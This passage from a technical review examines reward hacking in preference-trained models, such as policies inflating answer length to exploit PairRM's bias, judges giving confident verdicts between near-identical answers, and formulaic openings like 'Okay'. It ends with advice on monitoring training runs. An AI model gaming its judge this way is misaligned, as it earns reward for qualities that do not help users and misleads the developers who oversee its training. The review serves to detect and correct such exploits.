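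The two quality measures in the table, neither of which was used as a training reward, also rose for the policy trained on raw scores. Either Wang and colleagues tested a checkpoint from before the worst of the drift, or these measures don't detect darkness well. Even UnifiedReward scored the raw-score policy lower (3.14) than the one trained on win rates (3.20), which is odd if the raw-score policy had learned to exploit it.

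A further test flipped each pairwise verdict with 10% probability, and the UniGenBench score dropped only to 67.9. This shows that training tolerates random errors, but not whether it tolerates the consistent errors that a policy learns to exploit.

*ReinDriveGen* (2026) reports a similar advantage for pairwise rewards in generating images of driving scenes. Training on separate scores sometimes produced artefacts, while the pairwise reward gave vehicles better shapes and textures. The comparison covers five scenarios and relies on visual inspection of examples. The scores and the pairwise verdicts also came from different models.

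### Longer answers under bounded rewards

In text generation, policies most often exploit the reward by writing longer answers. Iterated IPO is a hard test of the claim that bounds prevent this, because IPO maximises a bounded win rate and its loss also limits the gap between two answers. The table adds answer lengths, raw win rates and maths scores to Wu and colleagues' results for three rounds on the Mistral model, with PairRM as the training judge.

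| Round | Characters per answer | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,676 | 17.1% | 14.7% | 41.9 |
| 1 | 1,693 | 23.8% | 20.8% | 43.8 |
| 2 | 2,660 | 21.1% | 23.4% | 39.2 |
| 3 | 2,760 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 37.5 |

The first round of IPO training improved all the results and barely changed the length of answers. In the second round, answers became 57% longer, and the raw win rate rose while the length-controlled win rate fell. PairRM still ranked each round's policy above the previous one. It also ranked the final IPO policy above the final SPPO policy, although GPT-4 rated the SPPO policy much higher. Wu and colleagues conclude that IPO exploited PairRM's bias toward long answers. The drop in maths scores supports the view that training had gone wrong, because whether a maths answer is correct doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

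The experiment doesn't show that IPO's bound made things worse. Repeated DPO, whose target gap has no limit, finished with shorter answers (2,189 characters) and a better length-controlled win rate, but its maths score fell further, to 32.3. Wu and colleagues also chose each method's hyperparameters by its PairRM win rate on held-out prompts, which favours settings that exploit PairRM best.

"Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment" argues that SPPO did not over-optimise PairRM, because PairRM could still improve the finished policy's answers. Using PairRM to choose the best of 16 samples raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.5% to 32.1%. However, the same procedure raised the win rate of Snorkel's DPO model from 26.4% to 30.0%, even though that model's answers were long, averaging 2,736 characters. A judge can therefore remain useful for choosing among a policy's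 answers after the policy has learned to satisfy one of the judge's biases.

Repeated rounds of training do not always reduce performance. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) reports that over three rounds of Direct Nash Optimization, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%. A weaker Mistral model's win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%.

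Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) provide more recent evidence on the sigmoid reward in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO for 400 steps, using a reward of the same form as PAR and a KL weight of 0.001. Their remedy for length inflation, GR³, multiplies this reward by a factor that falls as an answer gets longer relative to its group.

| Model and training | Arena-Hard score | Tokens per answer | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Tokens per answer |
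|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, start | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Sigmoid reward | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Sigmoid reward with GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, start | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Sigmoid reward | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Sigmoid reward with GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

With the sigmoid reward alone, both models' answers at least doubled in length. The smaller model gained 19 points on Arena-Hard, which Li and colleagues ran without length control, and lost 6 on the length-controlled test. Judged by Arena-Hard alone, the run would have looked like a success. A fixed bound and a reference answer didn't prevent the growth in length. The experiment can't show whether the sigmoid slowed it, because there was no run with raw scores.

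The penalty that fixed the problem was remarkably small. The factor is

1/(1 + α × length/average length),

with α = 0.00133 for chat. An answer twice as long as the average therefore loses only about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. Saturation probably explains why this was enough. Leads of 7 and 8 points over the reference earn 0.9991 and 0.9997, so the length factor outweighs a whole point of score, and GRPO then scales the resulting differences up to full size. By the same reasoning, a similarly tiny bias towards long answers could determine the update in the other direction.

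### Confident wins between near-identical answers

The spurious wins that S-SPPO corrects are another way in which a bounded reward can mislead the policy, since nothing about the range from 0 to 1 prevents them. Chen and colleagues measured how similar in meaning two answers were with a separate embedding model, and found confident verdicts from PairRM even at similarities above 0.9. Their correction uses this similarity, S:

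calibrated win rate = 1/2 + (1 − S) × (win rate − 1/2).

With S = 0.9, a win rate of 0.8 becomes 0.53, and at η = 1,000 the target drops from 300 to 30. S is the same for both answers, so their calibrated probabilities of beating each other still sum to 1 and the game remains symmetric. S-SPPO also adds a loss term that pushes apart the policy's internal representations of the two answers, so that the policy can still distinguish them.

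Chen and colleagues attribute the "policy degeneration" they see in SPPO to these overconfident verdicts. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, SPPO's score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard and from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench between the first and third rounds. S-SPPO's score rose from 30.0 to 31.5 on Arena-Hard and from 8.03 to 8.22 on MT-Bench. These changes are small, and SPPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose in every round, so "degeneration" seems too strong.

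The ablation is better evidence that the shrinking helps. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate was 44.8% for plain SPPO, 46.2% with calibrated targets, 45.2% with the extra loss term and 47.5% with both. But the full method's answers were about 7% longer than SPPO's, so it didn't fix the growth in length.

Answers with similar meanings can also differ in quality. Two solutions to a maths problem may differ only by a minus sign, and two pieces of medical advice only by the word "not". An embedding model may rate such pairs as nearly identical, and the formula then weakens a preference that should be strong.

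### Whether a comparison is harder to fool

One reason to expect less exploitation is that the reward is bounded. Another is that a judge who sees a correct answer next to a wrong one should be harder to persuade that the wrong one is right. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this by having a language-model judge pick the better of two solutions that the policy had written to the same problem.

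The policy learned to exploit this pairwise reward faster than it learned to exploit a baseline that used the same number of judgements. Comparisons trained the policy efficiently towards whatever the judge preferred, and the judge preferred solutions partly for reasons other than correctness. A more sensitive judge also gives the policy a clearer signal about the judge's biases. This was a side study that did not analyse in detail how the exploits worked, but it is still a reason not to treat fast progress on a pairwise reward as a good sign.

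### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments uses an independent judge to compare pairwise and scalar rewards at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Fu et al. and Wang et al. compare policies after similar amounts of training, and the debate experiment matches the number of judgements.

Comparing policies at equal KL matters because a bounded reward can make the policy change more slowly, so after the same number of steps it may look less exploitative only because it has changed less. The PAR results fit this explanation well, since all the rewards had similar best checkpoints and PAR's policy never reached the scores at which the others failed. If the explanation is correct, training on the raw score and stopping early would work about as well, as long as the developer notices when to stop.

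A cleaner experiment would train three policies from the same starting model and the same human comparisons. One would be rewarded with a raw score, one with the sigmoid of that score's lead over an opponent's, and one with the output of a pairwise model. All three would use the same update rule, and the rewards that need opponents would draw them from the same source. At regular intervals, the experiment would measure each policy's KL divergence from the starting model and have an unrelated judge, backed by human raters, compare its answers with the starting model's. If the raw-score and sigmoid policies had the same curve of judged quality against KL, bounding the reward would only affect the speed of training. If the pairwise model's curve were above both, the benefit would come from the pairwise model.

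### Monitoring a training run

Until someone runs that experiment, a developer has to assume that the policy can exploit any preference reward, and watch for signs that it has. Before training, it helps to set aside several hundred prompts and choose a second judge, ideally from a different model family and trained on different data. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a second judge, and only for evaluation. That judge compares the trained policy's response with the starting model's, and in a separate test it labels single responses as hacking or not. The separate test is useful because a comparison can miss a flaw that both responses share.

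The second judge should see each pair in both orders. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) counts a win only if the judge picks the same response both times, and treats everything else as a tie, worth half a win. With 500 prompts, the standard error of the win rate is at most about 2.2 percentage points, so a one-point change between evaluations means little.

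At each evaluation, both judges should compare the current policy with the starting model and with several past checkpoints. The past checkpoints matter because the win rate against the starting model soon saturates. The pattern of verdicts also helps to identify the problem:

- If the training judge reports steady gains over past checkpoints but the second judge reports ties or losses, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.
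- If the training judge itself prefers an older checkpoint to the current one, although each checkpoint beat the one before, the policy may be moving in a cycle.
- If both judges report gains, they may still share a bias, so people should read a random sample of the answers.

The developer should plot the average length of the policy's answers on the same chart as the reward. If length rises, the developer can recalculate the win rate using only pairs of answers similar in length, say within 10% of each other. If the policy's lead mostly disappears, length probably explains the lead. The prompts that produce such pairs aren't a random sample, so the developer should also ask people whether the extra text in the longer answers is useful.

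The paraphrase test is worth repeating during training, using near-duplicates from the current policy's samples. An embedding model can suggest pairs, but people should check them for changed numbers and negations. If the judge's probabilities for these pairs move further from 1/2 as training continues, the judge is increasingly rewarding differences that don't matter. Shrinking the targets, as S-SPPO does, is a quick remedy, while retraining the judge on labelled ties addresses the cause.

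Some exploits are visible only across many prompts. When Baldo and colleagues trained a model on clinical counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%, although no single reply looked wrong. Their method, Dynalize, has a separate language model read 32 sampled answers every five training steps and describe suspicious patterns that the reward seems to favour. A judge then subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that shows one of these patterns. In creative writing, this raised the best benchmark score from 58.9 to 62.1 and the final score from 54.8 to 60.5. A developer can also leave out the automatic penalties and have a separate model list suspicious patterns for people to check. The list should cover the policy's reasoning as well as its answers, since Baldo and colleagues found repeated patterns in both.

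When the second judge's win rate falls in two consecutive evaluations while the training reward rises, the safest response is to pause training and return to the checkpoint that the second judge rated highest. A heavier KL penalty or a lower learning rate may delay the exploit, but the developer still has to find what the training judge overrates and correct that error. Choosing checkpoints by the second judge also gradually selects for that judge's biases, so the final evaluation needs new prompts and either human raters or a third judge.
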